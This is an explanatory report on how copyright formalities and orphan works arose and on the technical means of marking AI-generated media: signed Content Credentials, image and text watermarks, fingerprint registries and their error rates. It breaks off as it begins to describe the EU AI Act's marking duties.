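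Preregistration is a newer optional filing. In 2003 someone leaked an unfinished copy of the film *Hulk* two weeks before its release. Universal, the studio, could not sue until it had registered the film, which it had not planned to do until the film opened. Congress responded in 2005 by creating preregistration, which lets owners of certain unfinished works sue as soon as they file a short online form, without depositing a copy. They can also claim statutory damages and attorney's fees for infringements that begin after they file.

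Oliar and Matich, in *Copyright Preregistration*, collected all 6,086 preregistrations made from the launch in November 2005 to the end of 2012. The yearly number rose from 331 in 2006 to 1,169 in 2010 and was 1,064 in 2012. From 2008 to 2012 owners preregistered 5,161 works, while the Copyright Office recorded about 2.3 million ordinary registrations, or roughly 450 for every preregistration. However, most kinds of work weren't eligible for preregistration, and most owners have little reason to fear a leak.

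Trade groups for music, publishing, software and advertising photography sought access to preregistration, and the Copyright Office let in every group that asked. Apart from film and television companies, large businesses then hardly used it. Three of the six biggest publishers never preregistered anything, and the other three preregistered 14 books between them. The top 25 video game developers preregistered five games, and the ten largest software companies preregistered nothing. Most of the filings came from individuals, small businesses and others who used the system once.

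Most people who paid $115 to preregister a work also seem not to have registered it later. Someone who preregisters a work must register it in full within three months of publication, or within a month of learning of an infringement if that comes sooner. Otherwise they lose the right to sue over early infringements. Oliar and Matich found a later registration for only 41% of the preregistered works, or 27% excluding two television businesses that filed in bulk. They may have missed some, because seven of the 70 top-grossing films they checked had registrations that didn't properly mention the preregistration. Other works may never have been published, in which case the owner had no general deadline to meet.

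Ordinary registration has held up better, but it hasn't kept pace with the amount that people create. Landes and Posner report more than 420,000 registrations in 1977, slightly more than the Copyright Office made in fiscal 2025. The US population has grown by more than half since then, and nearly everyone now carries a camera. The two totals aren't perfectly comparable, since one registration can cover a group of works. Today's registration rate can't be calculated, because nobody counts all the works that copyright now covers, which include holiday snapshots. The 2025 total also doesn't show how many of the registered works contain AI-generated material.

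### Why most owners didn't file

An owner might not file because the work has no value left, they don't know the rule, they forget, or filing costs too much. The records contain much better evidence about the work's value than about the other three reasons.

In 1932, books and pamphlets had the same legal status, fee and renewal deadline. Yet owners renewed 28% of the important books that Carlstone et al. counted and only 758 of the 38,398 American entries in the pamphlet volume, or 2%. A sample of that volume consisted largely of advertisements and product manuals, which few people would want to copy 28 years later. Landes and Posner report that only 174 of 10,027 books published in the United States in 1930 were still in print in 2001. This figure exaggerates how much value the books lost, because keeping a book in print costs far more than renewing its copyright, but it suggests that many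 owners had little left to protect.

The same explanation fits preregistration. Companies whose own trade groups had lobbied for the scheme didn't use it, and ignorance can't explain that. Oliar and Matich think most people who preregistered a work but never registered it had given up on it or failed to sell it.

Leaving out worthless works does little harm to a copyright register, but it would do more harm to a register of AI content, because a picture that is worth nothing to its maker can still mislead many viewers.

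It is harder to measure how many owners failed to renew because they didn't know the rules. Wilkin suggests that publicity from Ringer's study might have prompted more owners to renew. The study appeared in 1961, when books from 1933 were due for renewal, but the renewal rate HathiTrust found rose only gradually, from 12.7% for books from 1932 to 13.2% for 1933 and 13.8% for 1934. The lack of a sudden jump doesn't show that owners already knew the rules, since few novelists would have read a Copyright Office study.

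Cost probably mattered less for a single book, since the renewal fee was $2 in the 1950s, but a photographer who wanted to renew fifty pictures had to pay fifty fees. Landes and Posner found that filings fell when fees rose, so many owners were evidently close to indifferent about whether to file.

Nobody has counted how many owners forgot to renew. Landes and Posner accept that some did, and suggest that companies' renewals would be a better guide to a copyright's value, presumably because companies were less likely to overlook a deadline, but they had no separate figures for companies. An individual author could easily forget a deadline 28 years away, or die before it and leave the renewal to relatives who didn't know it was due.

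Leaving the copyright notice off a book could also destroy its copyright, but this happened much less often than failure to renew. Of the 5,004 books from 1932 that HathiTrust reviewed, only 67, or 1.3%, entered the public domain for lack of a notice, while 2,759 did so for lack of a renewal. The difference is large, though some of the books the reviewers couldn't settle may also have lacked notices. Publishers added the notice when they still hoped to sell the book and a printer was already setting the page. Renewal was a separate job, done a generation later for a work that had usually stopped selling. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from forgetting and how much from lost value, but an automatic mark avoids both problems because it is made along with the file.

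## What information was lost when copyright became automatic?

Each of the old formalities left a different record. The notice put an owner's name and a year on the copy. Registration put the claim in a file that the public could search. Deposit gave the government a copy of the work, so a later reader could check what the entry referred to. Renewal showed that after 28 years somebody still valued the copyright enough to file a form and pay a small fee.

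Suppose a film producer in 1970 wanted to adapt an American novel published in May 1935. The title page gave the owner and the year, so the producer knew to look for a renewal filed between May 1962 and May 1963. If nobody had filed one, the novel was free to use. Otherwise, the renewal entry named the person who had filed it, and the Copyright Office's files gave an address less than ten years old.

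A producer who finds a short story posted online in 1995 has much less information. Copyright has covered the story since the author wrote it down, and it lasts until 70 years after the author's death. The author didn't have to sign the story, date it or file anything. The producer may have to work out who the author was, whether they are still alive and, if not, who inherited the rights.

### How a work becomes an orphan

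An orphan work is one that may still be in copyright but whose owner can't be identified or found. *Orphan Works* (Sigall, 2006), the Copyright Office's testimony to the US Senate, lists the usual obstacles: the copy may carry too little information, the rights may have passed to someone else, or the existing records may have gaps or be hard to search. A work isn't an orphan if its owner receives a request and ignores it, because owners have the right not to answer.

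Photographs are a large part of the problem, possibly most of it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Orphan Works and Mass Digitization* (2015). Prints often never had a caption or have lost it, so a researcher has no name to look up. Books usually carry a name, but the publisher may have closed and the author's heirs may not know they own anything.

Anyone who uses an orphan work risks a lawsuit if the owner turns up later. Many archives and documentary makers therefore leave such works out, even when the owner might not have minded.

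### How many orphans there are

Nobody has a reliable count of orphan works. A work only qualifies as an orphan after a search for its owner has failed, and searches are expensive. In 2005 the Copyright Office asked the public for examples and received more than 850 comments. Sigall reports that about half described something that could fairly be called an orphan work, while about 40% didn't mention a missing owner. The commenters were not a representative sample, so these figures can't show how common orphan works are. The Office concluded that the problem was real but "elusive to quantify". In 2015 it called the problem widespread and significant, but still relied mostly on other people's estimates.

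Some of these estimates came from a British government consultation in 2011 and 2012, in which museums and libraries reported on their own collections. The last column below multiplies their percentages by the size of each collection.

| Collection | Items | Estimated share of orphans | Implied number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial War Archive | 11,000,000 | 20% | 2,200,000 |
| National Library of Scotland, books | 1,500,000 | About 25% | 375,000 |
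| Natural History Museum, books | 1,000,000 | 20% | 200,000 |
| Natural History Museum, other items | 500,000 | 25% | 125,000 |
| European film archives | 3,200,000 | 4–7% | 128,000–224,000 |

The round percentages are probably informed guesses, since no archive could have searched for the owners of eleven million items. A 2009 British study estimated the national total at about 13 million orphan works, and possibly as many as 50 million. A 2010 study estimated that the EU had nearly three million orphaned books.

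American estimates vary just as much. The U.S. Copyright Office cites studies that put orphans at 17% to 25% of published works in libraries and up to 70% of specialised collections. It also cites estimates of at most 25% for Google's scanned books in 2009 and about 50% for HathiTrust's in 2011, although Google had helped to scan most of HathiTrust's collection. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, told the Office that the problem appeared "vastly overstated" for books. The Guild may be right about the higher figures, because nobody has looked for most of the supposedly missing owners.

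Cornell University's library spent more than $50,000 of staff time trying to find the copyright owners of 343 out-of-print books it wanted to digitise. It could not identify or locate the owners of 198 of them (58%). The search cost about $146 per book, or $345 for each book whose owner the library found, before any payment for permission.

### What it takes to check one book

Reviewers at HathiTrust, the digital library whose renewal figures appear above, usually have the easier task of determining whether an old book is still in copyright. For American books published from 1923 to 1963, they can often settle that by checking the renewal records.

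*Finding the Public Domain* (Adler, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. Software first picks out suitable books, leaving out translations, dissertations and federal government documents. A reviewer then opens the scanned book and searches Stanford University's database of renewals for the author's full name, the surname alone, the full title and keywords from the title. Several searches are needed because the renewal may be under a slightly different name. The reviewer also looks through the book for material by other people, such as photographs, which may have copyrights of their own.

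The reviewer then marks the book as public domain, in copyright or undetermined. Besides the second review and expert ruling described earlier, HathiTrust paid the Copyright Office to recheck samples of the results. Wilkin reports that accuracy eventually exceeded 99%.

The extra checks are necessary because a first search can miss a renewal. Library Journal's *Steering an Elephant* reports that the first reviewers of Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* found no renewal and concluded that it was in the public domain. A further check showed that the story had first appeared as a serial, so its renewal was in a different category of the Copyright Office's records. Stanford's database covers mainly books, so a reviewer checking a photograph or a magazine may have to page through scans of the printed catalogue, because their searchable text is unreliable.

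HathiTrust passed a million copyright reviews in June 2022 (Price, 2022, *HathiTrust Copyright Review Passes 1 Million Milestone*). By then its member libraries had contributed more than 80,000 hours of staff time (Knowledgespeak, *HathiTrust Copyright Review Program passes 1 million milestone*), which works out at roughly five minutes a book. Three federal grants also supported the project, so the true cost was higher, but it was still far less than Cornell spent per book because a reviewer who finds no renewal doesn't have to look for an owner.

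HathiTrust has also reviewed books from Britain, Canada and Australia, which never required renewal. For these, the reviewer needs to know when the author died. Without that date, the reviewer may be unable to settle the copyright status of any of the author's books. Adler and colleagues advise reviewers to mark a book as undetermined if its author is probably anonymous, because anonymous authors are so hard to tell from obscure ones.

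### Did the end of formalities cause the loss?

Landes and Posner think the lack of registration makes copyright owners so expensive to trace. Nobody could find Homer's heirs if the *Iliad* were still in copyright, but Landes and Posner argue that landowners would be just as hard to trace if nobody registered who owned land. They suggest that copyright owners re-register every ten or 25 years and report every sale and change of address. A notice on each copy would also spare people from searching the register for works that were no longer protected.

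The old American register fell well short of this. An owner filed at most twice in 56 years, and an address from the second filing could be decades out of date when someone needed it. Wilkin points out that the printed catalogue, the version most libraries can consult, left out addresses.

Many sales of copyrights also went unrecorded. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson reports in *Comments of Pamela Samuelson in Response to the Department of Commerce* that the Copyright Office registered about 670,000 works in fiscal 2011 but recorded only 10,298 transfer documents. The gap exaggerates the number of missing transfers, since one document can cover many works and many copyrights are never transferred. But recording a transfer is optional, so a search of the register can lead to someone who sold the rights long ago.

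Much archival material was never registered. Before 1978, federal copyright mostly covered published works, while state law protected unpublished ones indefinitely without any filing. A box of family letters from 1900 would therefore be difficult to clear for use even if Congress had kept every formality. This may be one reason the estimates for specialised collections are so high.

The old system limited the number of orphan works among published works mostly by ending copyrights. Roughly half of the American books HathiTrust has reviewed are in the public domain, so nobody needs to find their owners. For the 16% that somebody renewed, the register lists a name filed between 1950 and 1991, but a user still has to find that person or their heirs.

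Wilkin suggests that libraries could seek permission for these renewed books, of which HathiTrust had about 55,000. If the searches had the same average cost and success rate as Cornell's, the libraries would spend about $8 million and find the owners of fewer than half. This estimate is rough because the owners of renewed books may be easier to find.

Longer copyright terms made the problem worse. Extensions raised the total term of a renewed copyright from 56 years to 95, so a name and address filed at renewal may have to stay useful for 67 years instead of 28. Landes and Posner are right that a good register could handle this, but the United States didn't have one that kept track of owners.

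The timing in Britain also suggests that abolishing formalities wasn't the whole cause. If dropping them in 1911 had been enough to create a crisis, British libraries should have faced one generations before American libraries did. Yet official reviews in both countries examined the problem in 2006, soon after Google began scanning millions of library books. Orphan works may have been common in Britain long before that, but few people had reason to look for so many copyright owners at once.

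van Gompel lists several other changes that made permission harder to obtain. Amateurs now produce huge numbers of protected works, and the internet lets people find works from countries whose law they don't know. Copyright also covers more kinds of work and gives rights to more kinds of owner. Knowing every owner wouldn't solve the problem for a library that wanted to put a million books online, since it would still have to negotiate with them all.

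Making copyright automatic removed an easy way to tell that a published work was free to use. Sigall explains that users must now generally assume that a work is protected, and often can't check in the register. Searching for a missing renewal, as HathiTrust does, doesn't work for American books published from 1964 on, because Congress made their renewal automatic. An instruction manual published with a proper notice in 1965 will stay in copyright until the end of 2060, even if its publisher closed in 1970.

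### Later attempts at repair

American copyright owners can still register their works voluntarily. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Updated Version of Copyright Registration and Recordations Bulk Dataset* (2026) describes about 22 million registration records from January 1978 to June 2025. But Samuelson says owners register only a small percentage of eligible works, and argues that the existing rewards for registering aren't strong enough.

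The Copyright Office has mostly tried to protect users who search for a copyright owner and can't find one. It proposed that a user who had searched diligently should owe only a reasonable fee if the owner later appeared. The Senate passed a bill along these lines in 2008, but Congress adjourned without enacting it. Photographers and illustrators were among the main opponents of the original proposal. Many already found it too expensive to sue people who used their work without permission, and some copyright owners doubted that even a voluntary register would help much with photographs.

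The EU and the United Kingdom went further. The EU's Orphan Works Directive lets certain institutions, such as libraries, copy orphan works and put them online for non-commercial purposes. In October 2014, the UK added a licensing scheme that is open to anyone and also covers commercial use. An applicant must search the UK's register of orphan works, the EU's database and other sources listed for that type of work. The government can then grant a licence for up to seven years, valid only in the UK. It keeps the fee for eight years in case the owner comes forward.

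Older licensing schemes elsewhere had attracted few users. By 2015, Canada had issued fewer than 300 licences and South Korea ten, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Japan granted 82 between 1972 and 2010, but these covered 158,601 works, an average of more than 1,900 each. The schemes may have suited a few large projects better than a teacher who wanted to use one photograph.

The likely reason is that a licence removes the legal risk but leaves the applicant to pay for the search. At Cornell's rate, someone who wanted to reprint one forgotten book would spend about $146 looking for the owner before applying.

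France instead left it to owners to opt out. Its national library lists twentieth-century books that are no longer on sale, and authors and publishers have six months to object before a collecting society can license digital editions. The list reached about 99,000 titles, but owners had reportedly made only 2,500 objections by October 2013. The list grew because the library compiled it without waiting for owners to come forward. However, so few objections don't show that the other owners agreed, since many may never have heard of the list.

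HathiTrust's work shows that people can rebuild some of the missing information and that it remains useful. HathiTrust's *Public Domain Champions* (2025) reports that reviewers opened 27,000 items in 2024. On 1 January 2025, HathiTrust opened another 4,000 without a new review because it had already recorded when their authors died.

Researchers can recover death dates because other people recorded them for other reasons. There may be no such record of AI's use in making a picture. If neither the tool nor its user records it, a researcher fifty years later may be unable to find out, even by examining the picture. A record made at creation needs no renewal because, unlike an owner's address, the fact doesn't go out of date.

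## How do automatic marks work, and what would a registry add?

A generator can easily record AI's role in a picture when creating it, but keeping that record connected to the picture is harder once people crop, compress and repost it. Content Credentials, watermarks and registries deal with this problem in different ways.

### How a tool signs Content Credentials

Before ChatGPT gives the illustrator the picture of the flooded harbour, the service writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as which tool made it, when, and that the tool was a generative model. The service then computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. It puts the assertions and the hash into a package called a manifest, signs the manifest with a private key that only the service holds, and adds a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms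 whose key it is.

To check the file, software first uses the signer's public key to test whether anyone has changed the manifest since the service signed it. It then recomputes the hash from the picture and compares it with the hash in the manifest. Finally, it checks the signer's certificate against a trust list of recognised signers. If a forger alters the picture, the hashes no longer match. If the forger also replaces the hash in the manifest, the signature check fails. If the forger signs a new manifest with a different key, the certificate for that key isn't on the trust list.

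IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, explains in its guide to Content Credentials that C2PA now lets only hardware and software sign manifests, which record how a picture was made, and vets products before adding them to its trust list. A newspaper that wants to identify itself as a photograph's publisher signs a separate identity statement with its own certificate.

When the illustrator repaints the figures, the hash stops matching. Editing software that supports the standard signs a new manifest for the new version and keeps the old one in the history. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes the result as a chain that can run from the generator to the published page. Software that doesn't support the standard may drop the manifest or leave one that no longer fits the picture.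 A mismatch shows that someone changed the file, but the change could be anything from a harmless crop to a body added to the floodwater.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature from a listed tool proves that the tool signed these statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. Fritz points out that C2PA doesn't require anyone to verify them, so false information can carry a valid signature. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with Australian, Canadian and British security agencies, likewise treats the metadata as claims by an identifiable signer.

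This problem is fairly small when an AI company signs the claim that its own model made a picture, because the company knows whether that is true and gains little by lying. It is bigger when the claim concerns something the tool can't observe, such as a caption or photographer's name that somebody typed in.

The signed history can also be incomplete. IPTC advises news publishers to strip the existing credentials at publication and sign a new manifest, because many tools can't yet remove sensitive details, such as a source's location, from the old one. This protects sources, but readers then depend on the publisher to repeat any earlier statement about AI use.

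Fritz, who finished the study in October 2025, also criticised the standard for accepting signatures made with expired or even revoked certificates. According to IPTC, later versions fixed some early weaknesses, for instance by requiring secure timestamps. A timestamp lets someone who examines a picture ten years later check whether the certificate was valid on the day of signing.

The metadata is also bulky, which gives image hosts a reason to remove it. Fritz reports that it often exceeds 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the picture it describes.

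### How SynthID marks a picture

In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) call signatures and AI watermarks functional opposites, because a signature should fail when someone alters the content, while a watermark should survive. Google's SynthID-Image is an example of software that can make a signal that survives alteration.

The system has two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical copy with a faint pattern across its pixels. The decoder receives a picture, without the original to compare it with, and returns a score for how likely it is to contain the pattern. During training, software applies random edits such as crops, compression and colour changes to marked and unmarked pictures, and the decoder has to tell the two groups apart. Gowal and colleagues write the goal as making this quantity as small as possible:

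E[ *ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + *ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), unmarked) ], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is a picture, *f*(*x*) is its marked copy, *τ* is a random edit, *g* is the decoder's output and *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong output. E is the average over many pictures and edits. The last part limits the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked copy to a small amount *ε*. A larger *ε* allows a stronger mark, but people are more likely to notice it.

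The mark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or the corporate customer that used it. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. A longer payload makes the mark harder to hide or easier to damage. Even automatic marking can have gaps, because nearly uniform pictures leave so little room for a pattern that a provider may choose not to mark them.

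Other systems add the mark during generation. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, favour this approach and argue that marks added afterwards are vulnerable to changes such as rotation. Google adds its mark afterwards so that one system can cover all its present and future models. It can't recall pictures already sent from its servers, so its detectors must keep recognising old versions of the mark.

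Google's test results give little reason to worry about rotation. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of everyday edits to 10,000 photographs and set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked pictures when the edits varied randomly in strength, and 99.72% when they were at their strongest. The next best system, Meta's Watermark Anything, detected 91% and 83% under the same conditions. Google ran this test on its own product and chose the edits, so an independent test might find a smaller gap.

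The detector also needs a cut-off between marked and unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues prefer to set it by comparing a picture's score with the scores of *n* pictures known to be unmarked. If *b* of them score at least as high, the picture's p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The p-value is the chance that an unmarked picture would score at least this high. With 999 comparison pictures, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so establishing a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 this way requires about 100,000 unmarked pictures. When the evidence is unclear, the detector can return no verdict.

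### How to hide a mark in words

A language model usually has several good choices for the next word, and a watermark can bias which one it picks. This method suits text, which has no pixels to adjust and in which readers can see every change.

In a simple scheme, software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves. It makes the model somewhat more likely to pick a word from one half, the favoured one, and divides the vocabulary again for the next word. After "the boats drifted towards the", the model might have chosen "harbour", "quay", "shore" or "rocks". If "quay" and "shore" are in the favoured half, they become more likely, and the sentence still reads normally. (Real systems work with tokens, which can be parts of words.)

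Someone with the key can recreate every division and count the favoured words. Text written without the key should contain about half. If *k* of *n* words are favoured, the test statistic is

*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the count varies by chance. For 200 words, chance would give about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A text with 130 favoured words has *z* = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. A person writing without the key would reach a score that high a little more than once in 100,000 texts.

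The mark is easier to detect in longer texts. If the model picks favoured words 65% of the time, a 400-word text would contain 260 of them, which gives *z* = 60/10 = 6. Chance produces a score that high in only about one in a billion texts. A 60-word comment with the same share would contain 39 favoured words and have a *z* of only 2.3. More than one in 100 human comments of that length would score at least that high by chance.

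Predictable text is also hard to mark. After "the capital of France is", a model should write "Paris" whichever half the word is in. Susser and colleagues explain that watermarks are therefore usually weaker in computer code than in stories. They also describe newer methods that guarantee nobody without the key can tell marked text from unmarked, so a watermark needn't make the writing worse.

The calculation assumes that each word in a human text behaves like a separate coin toss. A song that repeats its chorus breaks this assumption, because words that match the mark by chance are counted several times unless the detector ignores repeats. Gowal and colleagues report a similar problem with image payloads, whose bits usually don't behave like fair coin tosses, so they compare scores with those of real unmarked pictures.

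### What happens when a detector checks everything

A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would satisfy most teachers checking a single essay. But Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to check most of what people share on the web. If a platform ran this test on a billion human-made items, it would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. At the 0.1% rate used to compare SynthID-O with its rivals, it would wrongly flag a million. (Google may use a much stricter setting in its own products.)

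How reliable a flag is depends on how common marked items are. Suppose the detector catches 95% of them. If the platform also hosts ten million marked items, the detector correctly flags 9.5 million and wrongly flags 10,000, so about one flag in 1,000 is wrong. If the platform hosts only 10,000 marked items, the detector correctly flags 9,500 and still wrongly flags 10,000, so just over half of its flags are wrong.

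The platform could demand stronger evidence. A false-alarm rate of one in a billion requires a *z* of about 6, or 143 favoured words out of 200. The detector would then miss the marked text, which has only 130 favoured words.

Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better for measuring how much AI content a platform has than for judging individual items, much as health officials test wastewater to track a disease. If the detector flags 510,000 of a billion items and the platform expects 10,000 false alarms, roughly 500,000 of the flagged items are marked. The platform can estimate that total without knowing which flags are wrong. This is a strong argument for using watermarks in statistics, but it doesn't help a teacher who wants to know whether one picture is AI-generated.

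### How a registry finds a lost record

Unlike the copyright register, a provenance registry can use the picture itself as the search term.

One way to recover a manifest when the metadata is gone, which Young and colleagues favour, is to hide a number in the watermark. The generator stores a copy of the manifest under that number, and a checker uses the number to fetch it. The checker can still verify the manifest's signature, but the hash won't match a picture that someone has compressed or cropped, so the link between the picture and the manifest then depends on the watermark.

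The other way is to log a fingerprint of every output. Meta's PDQ, for example, reduces a picture to a 64-by-64 grid of grey pixels and summarises the broad pattern in 256 bits. Newer fingerprints use a neural network to describe the picture as a long list of numbers, which works better when the picture has been cropped or rotated. An archive can also register fingerprints of photographs that people have been sharing for years.

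Fingerprints become less reliable as the registry grows, because each search compares the picture with every record. With *N* records and a false-match probability of *p* per comparison, a search for an unregistered picture produces *N* × *p* false matches on average. If *p* is one in ten million, a registry of 100,000 pictures produces one false match per hundred searches, and a registry of ten million produces one per search. If Google logged a fingerprint for each of its ten billion watermarked images and video frames, the same error rate would produce 1,000 false matches per search.

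A numbered watermark scales much better if the number is long enough. TrustMark, a watermark that Adobe published, carries 61 bits, enough for about 2.3 billion billion different numbers. If ten billion numbers were registered, a detector that misread an unmarked picture as carrying a random number would match a registered one about once in 230 million misreadings.

### Testing watermarks and fingerprints together

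*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, October 2026) is the most direct test so far. It compared 12 watermarking and 35 fingerprinting methods that anyone can obtain. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni were employees of a company that develops provenance software, but the company had developed none of the methods tested.

For pictures, the researchers built a registry of 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings. They altered registered photographs in 35 ways, including compression, cropping, rotation, adding text and pasting into another picture. A search succeeded only if it found the right record and the match was strong enough. They set the required strength using half of a group of unregistered pictures, aiming for one false match per ten million comparisons, and checked it on the other half.

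They then watermarked the registered photographs and put the marked copies through the same changes to see whether the watermark and the fingerprint failed on the same copies. They ran similar tests on sound and video. The table gives the results for one pair of methods in each medium.

| Medium | Watermark and fingerprint | Watermark succeeded | Fingerprint succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
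| Images | TrustMark and DINOv2 | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | Video Seal and ISCC | 92% | 62% | 92% |

Using both methods helped with images because their weaknesses differed somewhat. The watermark worked better on images with visual noise or added text, and the fingerprint on those with extra borders or a five-degree tilt. Both failed after large crops or sharp rotations, and when a picture was pasted into a screenshot. Adding the fingerprint barely helped with video.

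The 92% figure for video doesn't measure how often a registry would find the right record. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested whether the hidden number was close enough to the one they expected for that clip, but a viewer with an unknown clip doesn't know which number to expect. AudioSeal's 16 bits allow only 65,536 numbers, so a registry with more recordings than that would have to give some of them the same number.

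These percentages also don't predict how many marks survive on social media, because the researchers gave each kind of change equal weight. A typical upload compresses and resizes the image, and nearly all the image methods survived those changes. In Google's own test, TrustMark detected about 79% of marked pictures after everyday edits, far fewer than SynthID-O, so a registry using SynthID might recover more records. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested only openly available systems, which excluded SynthID.

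Detecting a watermark is easier than reading the number it carries. One setting of PixelSeal, the image watermark rated best overall, preserved 98.8% of its bits after ordinary JPEG compression, but all 256 bits were correct in only 32% of pictures. That accuracy is enough to confirm an expected number but not to look up an unknown one. Error correction solves this by adding extra bits, and TrustMark recovered every number in the same test.

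But error correction can also turn random noise into a valid number. Different versions of TrustMark falsely detected a watermark in 6% to 15% of 85 unmarked pictures, either in the original or after at least one of three mild edits. When the researchers instead required at least 74 of 100 bits to match an expected code, the false alarms disappeared. By the coin-toss calculation, chance would produce such a match less than once in a million tries. The test itself is much weaker evidence, because finding no false alarms in 85 pictures only rules out rates above about 4%. To reduce false alarms, a registry should ignore any number it never issued.

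A company that uses both methods must also add the watermark before it registers the fingerprint. Adding a watermark changed the fingerprint of many pictures, especially under ISCC, an international standard for identifying content. The registry matched 19% of altered copies when it held ISCC fingerprints of the unmarked originals, compared with 47% when it held fingerprints of the marked versions.

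The table compares the three mechanisms, treating the registry as a log of fingerprints.

| | Content Credentials | Watermark | Fingerprint registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the record sits | In the file | In the pixels, sound or words | In a database |
| What a checker needs | Public keys and a trust list | The right detector, and often a secret key | Access to the database |
| What a match can show | Signed details of the tool, time and edits | Which provider made it, or more if the mark carries a number | Whatever the provider stored |
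| After compression or resizing | The hash no longer matches, and the metadata may be gone | Usually still detectable | Usually still matches |
| False matches | Extremely rare while signing keys stay secret | A roughly fixed share of unmarked items | More common as the registry grows |
| Content already in circulation | Only copies that someone signs and reissues | Only copies that someone marks and reissues | Existing copies can match |

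### Pictures that nearly match

Kazempourradi and colleagues found that near-duplicates mattered more than the choice of fingerprint. Amazon's catalogue contains many nearly identical pictures, such as one design printed on cases for different phones. The researchers had removed such pairs before the main test. When they left them in and counted each picture as a separate item, they had to require much closer matches to keep false matches rare, and the share of altered copies that DINOv2 could identify fell from 61% to 19%.

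They tried to fix this with a second check that compared details in the two pictures, but it didn't improve detection at the same level of false matches, because the near-copies shared most of their details. An AI company's log would probably have the same problem, because people often ask for several versions of a picture and keep one.

The confusion is harmless for some purposes. If the teacher's harbour matches the wrong one of four similar harbours from ChatGPT, it is still correct to conclude that ChatGPT made it, though the date or the editing history might be wrong.

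Edited photographs are more worrying. Suppose a photographer asks ChatGPT to remove a lamp post from a real picture of a flood, and OpenAI logs a fingerprint of the result. The original could then match an entry in a registry of AI output. In the benchmark, one fingerprinting method matched edited pictures to their originals in 99% of cases when the edit covered 1% of the picture, and in 33% when it covered a quarter. A watermark avoids this problem because only the edited version contains it. A registry could at least record whether the model generated the whole picture or changed an existing one, and show a stored thumbnail for people to compare with the picture they are checking.

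### What the records reveal

IPTC recommends storing thumbnails for this purpose. Thumbnails make mistakes easier to spot, but the registry then holds a small copy of everything people made, including pictures they never meant to publish.

Storing only fingerprints is more private, but some fingerprints still reveal a lot about the original picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a neural network to rebuild pictures from their fingerprints, and it produced blurry thumbnails with recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. Thumbnails rebuilt from DINOv2 fingerprints identified the right picture among 5,000 in 1.7% of cases, about 85 times the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers scrambled the fingerprints with a secret key, an attacker without the key did no better than chance. They recommend keeping raw fingerprints on the company's servers, since anyone can read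 a fingerprint published in a manifest.

A log becomes much more sensitive if it also names the user, because it could identify who made a satirical picture of a politician, for example. The registry doesn't need the user's identity to show that a picture came from AI, and Fritz notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't require data about the author.

Searches also create records. Fritz warns that when someone fetches credentials stored on a company's server, the company can see who is checking which content. A journalist who looks up a leaked picture may therefore reveal that they have it. Credentials inside the file avoid this, because a checker can verify them without contacting anyone.

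### Who would run the registry, and who could search it?

Each company currently decides how to store and search its own records. In September 2026, C2PA's list of recognised methods contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. IPTC says that under the standard, checking software should try every watermarking service on the list, because a picture with no metadata doesn't indicate which one to use. American copyright records had a similar problem until Congress centralised them in 1870.

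A single AI registry would be just as convenient, but it would combine records of what millions of people had made with different companies' tools. IPTC describes a less drastic option called signposting, in which the generator adds a second watermark that anyone can read. This watermark identifies the company whose service the checker needs to use, so the records can stay where they are. C2PA's guidance describes the method, but its technical standard didn't yet include it in July 2026.

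Running a registry also costs money for as long as anyone might want to search it. Gowal and colleagues suggest that providers may need to delete fingerprints after a set period, because storage costs and false matches both grow with the database. The registry would then still help people check a rumour that spreads within days of a picture's creation, but not a researcher looking into the picture fifty years later.

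There is some disagreement about how open the detectors can be. IPTC says watermarking systems must stay proprietary because people could reverse-engineer a published method. Cao and colleagues assume the method can be public as long as the key stays secret, as in most modern cryptography. Cryptography may be a poor guide to watermarking, because in a system like SynthID the trained networks largely serve as the key, and releasing them would help people trying to remove or forge the mark.

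Even a private detector's results can help someone remove the mark, since they can keep editing a picture until the detector stops finding the mark. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting how fast people can send queries. A limit of a few queries a minute would hardly affect the teacher, but a platform that wants to check every upload would need a separate agreement with each provider.

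## What do current laws require to be marked, and by whom?

Laws on AI-generated content put most of the work on the companies that build the tools, whereas copyright formalities required every author or publisher to file something. Some of these laws also impose duties on the platforms that distribute the content. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a generator in Europe, wherever it is based, so they cover most of the large toolmakers.

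### What the EU requires of toolmakers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains two duties about content. Providers must mark what their systems produce, and deployers must disclose deepfakes and some texts. (Two other duties cover chatbots, whose makers must tell people they are dealing with AI, and systems that read people's emotions or sort them by biometric data.)

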